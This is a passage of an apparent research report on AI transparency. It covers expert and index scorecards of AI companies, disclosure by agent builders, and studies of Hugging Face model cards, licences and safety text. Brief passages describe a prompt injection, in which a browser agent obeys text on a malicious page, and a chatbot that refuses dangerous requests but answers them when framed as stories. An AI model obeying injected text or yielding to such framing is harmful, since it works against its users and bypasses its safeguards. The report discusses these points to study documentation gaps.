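| Mistral | Follower | Mistral Large 3 | F | F | 0 |

All four followers failed on risk assessment. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but it presented the result as a measure of ability and did not discuss the risk. Meta and xAI fall between the two groups, so the gap remains whichever group they are counted in.

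The experts' grades reflected more than the number of tests. xAI published results in as many areas as OpenAI but got a D-. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no data on automated AI research. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its coverage, although the evidence sheets list manipulation tests for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI.

The leading labs' C+ corresponds to "partial assessments" on the institute's scale. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial for the model examined, though Anthropic had run two for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Outside testing was more common. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta gave outsiders access before release, but OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had already been using the model widely before outsiders finished testing.

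The framework grades are an imperfect measure of documentation because they depend partly on what a company promises. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and thresholds, but criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. Alibaba and Z.ai have no published framework, but they avoided an F because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams and for general commitments they had signed.

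Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. A company can earn a point in the FMTI for saying so publicly, but the statement counts against it when experts grade its practices.

Experts can consider a test's quality, which a yes-or-no question misses, but their grades are harder to check. The institute set no fixed weights for the six items, and not every expert graded every domain. It published only average grades, so a reader cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a split panel. The institute also has a position of its own, and its chair, Max Tegmark, calls for binding safety standards in an interview with Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. These problems cast little doubt on the followers' Fs, which are based on missing documents that anyone can look for.

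The reason the followers do so badly is less clear. Krishan points out that the top four companies are American and have closed models, while the open-weight developers cluster near the bottom. Tegmark declined to say whether nationality mattered or whether the top three did better because they were the richest and had worked on safety the longest. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

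### Agents built on other companies' models

Many companies build products on a leading lab's model and never train one themselves. Some of these products are AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a customer database to carry out tasks with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), hosted by MIT, documented 30 of them. Researchers from Cambridge, MIT and several other institutions reviewed 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that were open to the public and had either a large following or a prominent developer.

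Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information up to 31 December 2025, and a colleague checked every entry. The researchers recorded whether information existed and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The share was 44% for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for tools that automate work inside companies.

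Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from leading labs, as do the only three agents with documented outside testing. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, whereas capability scores had been published for nine. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each.

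Nearly all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from the leading labs, only Chinese developers use their own models. Staufer and colleagues describe relying on the underlying model's documentation as the norm for chat-based agents, but they do not count how many builders do so.

The researchers left the underlying model's features out of their entries, so a builder got no credit for a system card somebody else wrote. The count of 135 gaps therefore somewhat understates how much a customer can find out. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run only on OpenAI models, and a business that buys them can read OpenAI's system cards.

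Those cards do not cover everything a customer needs to know, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Perplexity's browser, Comet, gives users little opportunity to step in while it acts. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, an attack called prompt injection. A document that covers only the model cannot show how well a particular browser resists such attacks. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself.

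Builders of workplace agents treat safety largely as a matter of data security and compliance, and most of the documents they publish cover those subjects. They advertise certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects customer data. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one compliance standard on record. HubSpot also had an outside firm try to break into its system, but published neither the methods nor the results. Business customers evidently get some kinds of assurance when they ask, but so far these have seldom included tests of how an agent behaves.

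### Effects on society

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined reporting on seven subjects other than dangerous capabilities: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders.

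Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on every subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject and 1 for a vague mention, such as a warning that the model may be biased. It got 2 for a test score with little explanation and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to interpret it.

Developers scored an average of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so the studies they found nearly always covered the subject, while a developer's release document could get a 0 on every subject it left out. The comparison still shows where the detailed evidence comes from. On bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, outsiders often supply thorough tests where developers report little or nothing.

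Outsiders cannot do the same for energy use, cost or labour, because they need figures that only the developer has. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data or moderation labour, and outsiders did almost no work on it either. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models, mainly American and then Chinese ones, so if a little-known developer publishes nothing on bias, anyone else is less likely to report on it.

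Reuel and colleagues give average scores for a sample of 16 developers. Google leads with 1.30, followed by Meta with 1.18 and the Canadian company Cohere with 1.00. DeepSeek, at 0.77, is ahead of OpenAI at 0.74 and Anthropic at 0.51. Z.ai and AI21 Labs share last place with 0.29. The three leading labs average 0.85 and the 12 clear followers 0.57. Both averages are below the score for a vague mention.

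These averages combine models from several years, which raises the scores of companies that used to report more. Meta reported detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned the subject only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Environmental reporting has fallen furthest, from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Companies once published environmental figures, so lack of a method cannot fully explain the decline.

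The team also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers. One company interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help a product's adoption, affect business measures or satisfy a regulation. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content got more attention because an offensive answer can embarrass a company. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the scores, which are highest for sensitive content and close to zero for labour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that developers of frontier models rarely report responsible AI test results.

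### Reporting after release

Most model and system cards come out before anyone knows how customers will use the model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers the period after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, researchers at the non-profit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists the 13 organisations they covered: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

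The researchers looked for public evidence of four practices, which they divided into 19 processes. They then rated progress since 2025 for "practice leaders" and for the rest of the field:

- **Sharing information on use:** significant progress among the leaders. The summary rates the rest as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.
- **Sharing or enabling research on social effects:** moderate progress in both groups.
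- **Reporting incidents and policy violations:** moderate among the leaders, limited elsewhere.
- **Sharing user feedback:** moderate in both groups.

The summary does not name the practice leaders, so these ratings cannot show whether the leading labs are ahead of the followers. The ratings also measure progress, so a company that started from nothing could make moderate progress and still report very little. The previous year's report, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, gives some idea of where companies started. They were collecting information about use and violations but generally not publishing it, though Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude were an early exception.

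Partnership on AI points out that a company that hosts its own model can study how customers use it without exposing individuals. Open-weight developers lack usage records for downloaded copies. Some gaps affect the whole field. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are.

### Why the rankings differ

General transparency covers how a company makes and sells its model, while safety transparency covers which harms it tested for, what it found and what it did about them. A company can be open about its data and computing power without running extra tests, but to publish results on biological weapons, it first has to design the tests, find experts and pay for the work.

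OpenAI finished only three points ahead of DeepSeek in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI almost no points for data and hardware. But for risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave OpenAI a C+ and DeepSeek an F.

The choice of companies matters even more. Eight companies appear in both scorecards, and the three leading labs rank highest among them in both. The followers that beat these labs in the FMTI (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) are missing from the AI Safety Index because the institute mainly selects developers of the most capable models. No expert panel has graded these three followers on dangerous-capability tests. Their models may need fewer such tests if they are less capable, but that is harder to argue for Alibaba's or Z.ai's models.

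Some assessments appear to disagree because companies' reporting changed between them. The FMTI's scorers found no published risk results for Meta's Llama 4 or xAI's Grok 3. About a year later, the institute recorded tests in four areas for each company's newer model. Both companies had improved their documentation, though publishing more tests did not earn xAI a good grade.

Researchers in all these projects worked mainly from what companies chose to publish. A company with a blank entry may have run tests privately, and a detailed entry may describe a weak test or contain errors. Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers reported an evaluation and left it to later research to judge whether the evaluation was sound. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also found no evidence that any of the nine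 companies had hired independent experts to check its safety evaluations.

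## How many models on Hugging Face have a card, and which parts are filled in

The scorecards leave out individuals and small groups, so researchers study these developers with programs that download the record and README.md file of every model on Hugging Face, count the cards, and search the text for particular sections. This works for millions of models, but finding a heading or keyword doesn't show whether the text under it is true or useful.

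### Counts of the whole platform

On 4 July 2022, Hugging Face hosted 55,280 models, of which 21,902 (39.62%) had a card with something in it, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023). *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of 74,970 models had cards on 1 October 2022. The paper gives the share as 44.2%, but its two counts work out at 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

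Both counts are out of date, since the platform now hosts about 40 times as many models as it did in October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected 1,247,149 cards and reports that 67.04% of models had one. Those figures imply a total of about 1.86 million models, of which some 613,000 had no card. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) used data from 22 December 2025 and found no README file for 753,881 of 2,305,649 models, so about 67.3% had one. The share had hardly changed since the previous count, but the number of models without a card had grown by about 140,000.

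The table sets these counts beside one of the most popular models, by Chae and colleagues.

| Date of data | Source | Models counted | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2022 | Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | All 55,280 | 39.6% (empty cards excluded) |
| 1 October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | All 74,970 | 42.8% |
| 2025 (published in August) | Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million | 67.0% |
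| 22 December 2025 | Bajcsy and Keyrouz | All 2.31 million | 67.3% |
| 11 January 2026 | Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded | 99.6% |

### Why 40%, 67% and 99.6% are not one trend

The last row covers a different population. Most models on Hugging Face have almost no users. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected 2,942,466 model records and found that only 97,940 of the models, or 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with 2,669,509 models in February 2026 and excluded the newest and smallest. Of the remaining 967,002, 93% had fewer than two likes. The top 500 are therefore a tiny and unusual group. The 2022 download figures suggest that model cards already covered popular models well at that time.

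Even among models with at least two likes, those with more downloads tend to have longer cards. Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 such models and found that the top 10% by downloads had a median card length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%.

The rise from 43% to 67% is a better comparison because both figures cover the whole platform. It reflects the habits of new uploaders much more than any effort to document old models, since the models of October 2022 make up only about 4% of those that Laufer and colleagues counted. Between the two counts, the platform gained about 1.79 million models and 1.22 million cards, or 68 cards for every 100 models. The ratio was the same in the months up to December 2025. The share of models with a card has probably levelled off at about two-thirds, and it would change much only if uploaders' habits or Hugging Face's rules changed.

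Software produces many of the cards, so more cards do not mean that more people are writing documentation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines cards from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. The most common format was the card that Hugging Face's training program, the Trainer, generates when a training run ends. Such a card can list the exact training settings because the program has them, but it explains what the model is for or where it fails only if the developer adds that information.

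Word counts suggest that developers often leave the model card template unfinished. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in all 1,576,152 README files that they could process. Apart from common words such as "the", the most frequent were "information" and "needed", and "optional" came fourth. The most likely explanation is that blank fields in Hugging Face's template contain the placeholder "More Information Needed". Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat frequent words as a sign of what the community considers good practice, and propose using them to update a draft documentation standard. If the placeholder explains the result, some of those words only reflect fields that developers left blank.

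The counts also include files that are not really documentation. The shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' collection has 11 characters. Bajcsy and Keyrouz removed 14 files, totaling 56.52 gigabytes, because they contained model weights uploaded as README.md. Such files barely affect the totals, but unfinished templates could affect them a lot. The median card in 2025 had 238 words, some of which may be template text.

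### Which parts developers fill in

In 2022, developers most often used model cards to describe the model and how they had trained it. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues drew a random sample of 378 cards, and two of the researchers compared the headings with the sections Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Model details appeared in 93.7% of cards, training data in 57.7%, intended use in 52.4% and metrics in 6.9%. Ethical considerations and "caveats and recommendations" each appeared in one card (0.3%).

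In 31% of the cards, the section on intended use had a heading but no text, and only about a fifth of all the cards had any text there. The section on training data was empty in 30.2%. Software that adds the headings and leaves the uploader to fill them in would produce this pattern. One model in the collection imitated the tweets of Mike Pence, the former US vice-president, and its card had no section on ethical considerations or caveats.

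Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards in their dataset for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. The table shows their results next to those of the newest such scan, by Erfan and colleagues.

| Part of the card | All cards, 2022 | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | Models with over 100 downloads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | 39.4% name a dataset; 25.4% give training settings |
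| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | 16.7% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | Not reliably measured |
| Citation or paper | 14.4% | 67% | 13.5% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Licence | Not reported | Not reported | 73.1% |

The first two columns count only models with cards, while the third counts every model above the download threshold. The figures for limitations are close, at 17.4% and 16.7%, but documentation may still have changed, because the 2026 group contains the most popular 3% of models, which one would expect to be better documented than average. The comparison shows no sign of improvement, but the methods differ too much to establish a decline.

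A filled-in section may also contain less than its heading suggests. Liang and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups sentences by subject, to see what developers wrote. Of the cards with a training section, 39.5% gave settings such as batch size and 32.7% described the training data. Since 74.3% of cards had a training section, only about a quarter of all cards described the data. Evaluation sections mostly gave a single score for a whole test set rather than separate results for different groups of people, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

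Developers of popular models were much more likely to warn their users. Among cards with a limitations section, 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use, compared with 11.6% overall. Only 8.1% of the sections on a model's uses mentioned misuse.

Of the 32,111 cards, 639 had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those took the text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Developers may have written the section themselves on the other 97. In 2022, the share of cards with environmental or training sections was growing, while the shares for the other sections were falling. A rise in automatically generated cards could explain both trends, since a program can record its own settings and energy use but cannot judge a model's limits.

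Erfan and colleagues instead ran each of their 97,940 models through a program that compiles an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. The program reads the card, the metadata and the configuration files to fill in a fixed list of fields. On average, it could fill only 19.5% of the list's model-card fields. It found a value for energy consumption for 19 models and an assessment of safety risks for 9.76% of all the models.

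Some of the program's other results are hard to believe. It found no statement of intended use, no ethical considerations and no performance metrics for any of the 97,940 models, yet more than half of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read in 2022 had a heading for intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts text may affect which fields appear. The zeros are therefore better evidence of how the program works than of what developers write. This may also apply to its finding that only 211 models had a meaningful description.

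The figures for licences, datasets and papers are more reliable, because Hugging Face stores these in a standard format. They show that models documented well in one area tend to be documented well in others. Of the models with both a paper and a dataset listed, 49% also had a description of technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. Researchers who publish a paper have usually already written down how they trained the model and where it fails, so they can copy this into the card, while a hobbyist has to write it from scratch.

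Even detailed cards tend to leave out unsuccessful training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* examined 200 cards chosen at random from its pool and the cards of the pool's 100 most popular models. Three of the 200 reported results from more than one training run, and no card in either group reported how often training failed. Readers who follow a published recipe exactly therefore can't tell from the card how likely it is to work.

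### How cards and licences change in derived models

Laufer and colleagues used the base-model field in the metadata to draw family trees of models. One tree contains Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and its 146 descendants. Granite 3.1 has 18 "children", of which 5 are fine-tuned models and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants. The tree spans five generations.

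IBM's record score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not cover the cards of derived models, many of which come from other developers. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation model may have to read several cards by different authors to learn how it was made.

Across all the families, the parent's card is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. This implies roughly 10,000 characters for the parent and 5,000 for the child, so even the child's card is longer than the platform average of 3,576. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not on those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that the phrases come from particular training tools.

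A short card is sometimes reasonable. Someone who compresses a well-known model may only need to explain the compression and link to the original. But if a fine-tuned model's card lists only the training settings, users cannot tell whether its behaviour has changed.

Models in family trees nearly always have some kind of card, and most of the missing cards belong to models with no recorded relatives. Developers declare a model's parent in the header of the README file, which serves as the card, so a model without one usually cannot be recorded as a child. The pattern is therefore not evidence that people who adapt models take more care over documentation. Some of the 613,000 models without cards may well be derived from others, but nobody can tell from the platform's records.

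Licences change less often than cards, but the consequences can be greater. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 14.98% (about 48,000) had different licences. Most changes were to less restrictive terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. When the licence on a model derived from Gemma changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard licences without those conditions.

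The new label does not necessarily cancel the old terms, and a developer who replaces them may be breaking the original agreement. But users who see only "MIT" on a model's page have no reason to suspect that Google's restrictions might still apply. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers prefer openness more strongly than they fear legal action. Some of the changes could also be careless mistakes, since a licence label is a single line of metadata.

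Three audits of licences point the same way:

- Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models into software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence.
- *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looks at copyright notices. Of 58 links between a properly licensed dataset and a model, 16 kept the dataset owner's notice. Of 2,104 links between a properly licensed model and an application, only 121 kept the model owner's notice. The first sample is small because few datasets had a complete licence and notice to begin with.
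- *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises developers to check the licences of a model's training datasets as well as its own, and to treat a conflict or a missing licence as a risk.

This loss of information limits how far a leading lab's documentation can spread through its open-weight models. Google can attach conditions and a detailed card to Gemma, but each person who adapts the model decides what to carry over.

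### Training data disclosure, weighted by downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) weights models by downloads, so an abandoned experiment counts for less than a model with millions of users. The team, which included Hugging Face staff, used the platform's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models from each week, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Four trained annotators read the cards, and the accompanying papers where necessary, to see whether developers had named their training data and whether the data was public.

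| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The remaining downloads were mostly of models whose developers described the data only in general terms. Disclosure therefore fell by half while the share of models with a card rose by about half. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed data more often than models with public data.

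Part of the fall comes from how the annotators classified derived models. They considered only data the developer had added, so a derivative of a fully documented model counted as "not disclosed" if its card mentioned no new data. Quantized copies often involve no further training, and their share of downloads grew from almost nothing to 12.2%. If all of them counted as undisclosed, leaving them out would raise the 2025 figure from 39.8% to about 45%. Leaving out other repackaged copies could raise it somewhat more, but the decline would still be large.

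People also began downloading different kinds of models. Before late 2022, text encoders such as Google's BERT made up about three-quarters of downloads. These models turn text into numbers for search and classification, and their developers often used public datasets. By 2025 encoders made up a third of downloads, and downloads of models that generate text, images and video had grown. The model that a typical user downloads now comes with less information about its data, but the trend does not show that any particular developer became more secretive.

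Companies' share of downloads also fell, from 69.2% to 37.0%, while the share of individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Among companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team gained the most share, with 14% of downloads of models less than a year old. Neither is among the more open companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Published figures for data disclosure differ widely because researchers count different things. *Don't Trust the Label* cites an estimate that 7.1% of all models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the metadata. Erfan and colleagues found a dataset for 39.35% of models with more than 100 downloads. Longpre and colleagues' figure for 2025, 39.8%, is close only by coincidence. Erfan and colleagues gave every model equal weight and accepted any named dataset, while Longpre and colleagues weighted models by downloads and required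 the main datasets to be public.

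## What cards say and omit about safety

Researchers who want to know what developers tell users about risk have to read the wording of the cards, because a count of headings doesn't show whether a section contains a table of test results or a single sentence of warning. Chae and colleagues did this for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a card. The team found a stated licence for 425 models (85.0%) and safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%), but only 106 (21.2%) had a card that referred to an acceptable use policy.

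### Safety keywords on popular cards

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in 12 categories of risk from guidance on generative AI by NIST, the US standards agency. A card counts towards a category if it contains at least one of that category's keywords. The most common categories were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256); and harmful bias (183).

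It is very unlikely that half of the most popular models have cards that discuss weapons of mass destruction, as the figure of 256 implies. The keywords for this category include "weapon" and "nuclear", but also every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "coding capabilities" counts. The keywords for information security also include "capabilities", along with "availability". A card that explains how to set up a Python environment can count towards environmental impact, and the word "synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content.

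A one-line disclaimer is also enough for a card to count. Chae and colleagues describe no separate method for finding safety-specific fields, so the 75.2% figure probably comes from the same search and overstates how many cards contain useful safety information.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, measured how often a keyword search of this kind produces false matches. They started with the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023, of which 1,869 had cards. Their ethics keywords matched 656 of these cards. They read a random sample of 243 matches and found that 88 (36.2%) had nothing to do with ethics. The worst keywords were "private", which often described an unreleased dataset, and "disclaimer", which appears in a standard notice that Hugging Face's staff wrote the card. "Bias" also caused errors because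 it has a statistical meaning.

These counts imply that only about 22% of the 1,869 popular cards discussed ethics. Chae and colleagues' figure of 75.2% is for safety rather than ethics, and it covers a smaller, more popular group of models at a later date, so some of the difference may be real. But their keywords are so broad that false matches probably explain much of the difference.

Comparisons between developers are more reliable, since the same faulty keyword list applies to all of them. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models mostly contained few. But a high keyword count may only reflect a long card, so it does not show that Meta and Google tested their models more thoroughly. Chae and colleagues also converted the text of each card into numbers that represent its meaning, and found that cards from the same developer tended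 to cluster, so developers evidently have house styles.

### Cards that people read by hand

After removing the two worst keywords, Gao and colleagues grouped documents with nearly identical passages on ethics and kept one from each group. This left 265 documents: 186 Hugging Face cards, 41 model cards from GitHub and 38 GitHub README files. All of them discuss ethics in some way, so the percentages below would be much lower for cards in general.

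Of the 186 Hugging Face cards, 57% discussed risks in the model's behaviour. The most commonly discussed risk was biased output, at 39%, followed by objectionable content at 22% and false or unreliable statements at 21%. Some 28% listed unsuitable uses for the model, and 20% discussed deliberate misuse. Only 5% addressed what the developer had done about risks after building the model, such as a safety evaluation, and some of those stated only that the developer had done nothing.

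*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects, marking each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned bias and out-of-scope uses, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how a person can work out why the model gives a particular answer.

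These cards seem unusually complete, since Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that fewer than half of even the most popular models' cards had an evaluation section. Mamirov and colleagues chose their sample to cover different types and sizes of model, so it may not resemble the platform as a whole. They also counted a subject wherever it appeared, whereas scans that look only at headings can miss it. Across the 100 cards and the documents for five leading models, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

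Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, with extra weight given to safety. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of 200 possible points for tests of deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%. xAI's score is hard to reconcile with its low marks in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and from the Future of Life Institute's experts. Automated grading that favours detailed text can give a high score to a developer whose tests are weak, so the company rankings are less trustworthy than the pattern of gaps across topics.

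Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, read 389 cards for models that were popular for their type of task in February 2023. They concluded that developers gave limited information about training data and possible biases. Two people classified each card, distinguishing between training data given as a dataset on Hugging Face, as a link to a dataset elsewhere, and as a description with no link. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.93 for datasets on Hugging Face but 0.71 for descriptions without a link. Even careful readers disagree about when a vague description counts as disclosure, which is one reason published rates differ so much.

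*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew up 43 requirements for what cards should contain, based on 26 AI ethics guidelines along with documentation frameworks and earlier studies, and checked ten cards against them. Five were chosen at random from 22 that earlier researchers had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements between them, the trending cards covered 11, and all ten together covered 15. One card reported an audit, and none described a method for detecting bias.

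The full list of 43 requirements is a demanding standard for a model card. Some requirements, such as explaining how people learn that they are talking to an AI, suit a finished product better than a model. The original format by Mitchell and colleagues covers only 20 of them, so a developer could complete every section and still miss more than half. But any developer could advise users on how to reduce risks. Four of the five praised cards included such advice, and none of the trending cards did.

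The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Sample | Often present | Often missing | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Card (99.6%), licence (85.0%), safety-specific fields (75.2%) | Reference to an acceptable use policy (missing for 78.8%) | Broad keywords; one match is enough |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, published 2025 | Architecture, computing requirements, evaluation measures (each over 90%) | Interpretability (about 80%), bias (about 40%), safety evaluation (about 35%) | Superficial mentions count as present |
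| Gao and colleagues | 265 documents that discuss ethics, including 186 Hugging Face cards from December 2023 | Behavioural risks (57% of the Hugging Face cards), restrictions on use (51%) | Test results (94% of documents that discuss behavioural risks) | Leaves out cards that are silent on ethics |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389 popular cards, February 2023 | Permissive licences, where developers state one | Clear information on training data and bias | Covers one family of models, transformers |
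| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 cards, early 2025 | Intended uses, quality of data and results | Bias detection, explanations of outputs, consent of people in the data (all ten cards) | Very small sample; broad requirements |

The studies found different rates of cards mentioning safety because they chose different cards and counted different things. All of them found that technical description is more common than information about risk, and those that graded the detail found most statements about risk superficial.

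### Warnings without tests

Chae and colleagues identify two main omissions, though they do not count how many cards have either. One is that safety sections rely on general disclaimers, such as a statement that the model "may generate harmful content", which would be true of nearly any language model. These disclaimers leave out what a business needs to know before using the model, such as which harmful requests the developer tried, how often the model complied, and whether the safeguards still worked when a user framed the request as role-play or built up to it over a long conversation.

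Gao and colleagues found that, among documents that discussed a model's behavioural risks, 75.3% mentioned them only briefly, 18.5% gave an example and 6.2% gave test results. When developers mentioned bias, they most often did so in general terms (38%), without saying whether it concerned gender, race, language or anything else.

One of the brief mentions comes from Google, a leading lab, whose card for the language model FLAN-T5 warns that the model is potentially vulnerable to producing inappropriate content but gives no details to investigate. By contrast, a much less prominent developer, who uploads models under the name martin-ha, published a table of how a classifier for toxic comments performs across ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for this kind of breakdown. The card for T0_3B, from the research collaboration BigScience, gives a simpler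 but still useful example, reporting that the model answered yes when asked whether the earth is flat.

Many cards leave safety testing to the user. About 30% of the recommendations that Gao and colleagues found told downstream developers to assess the risks of their own application. Stability AI's card for StableBeluga-13B, for example, tells developers to do safety testing and tuning before they deploy the model. This is reasonable, since the original developer cannot foresee every use, but without that developer's own results, users have to start from nothing, and a hobbyist may skip the work altogether. Another 33% of the recommendations were general advice, such as to take "appropriate" measures. Only about a third of the documents with recommendations gave advice that a reader could act on, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

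Some safety text is boilerplate that doesn't describe the model. Gao and colleagues found 21 documents with the same stock sentence about research on bias in language models. On another 21 Hugging Face cards, the developer had kept the template's ethics headings and left a placeholder such as "More information needed" underneath. This supports the suspicion that many README files on the platform are unfinished templates.

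Developers who test their models seem more likely to write about risk. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found a strong association between the two in 7,902 Hugging Face projects. However, they describe 789 high performers on the platform's largest competitive leaderboard as "less accountable", so skill at building or testing models does not guarantee good safety documentation.

### Undisclosed influence from other models

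The other omission Chae and colleagues identify is provenance, because a card's base-model field leaves out models that influenced training only through their outputs or judgements. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

Suppose a small company takes an open-weight model and trains it on 50,000 answers from another company's chatbot. The chatbot refuses direct requests for dangerous help but answers some when they are part of a story. The new model may learn both habits. If the new model's card names only the base model, a careful user will look up the base model's safety tests, which don't cover any weakness learned from the chatbot.

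Nobody can measure this omission by reading cards, because a card that doesn't mention synthetic data may belong to a model that used none or to a developer who chose not to say. Chae and colleagues therefore propose a separate "safety card" with boxes for each kind of influence, the names of the models involved and the share of training data that came from them. In their sample entry, a developer discloses that Gemini 3.5 generated the training data and warns that the new model's safety behaviour may reflect Google's model in ways nobody can fully verify.

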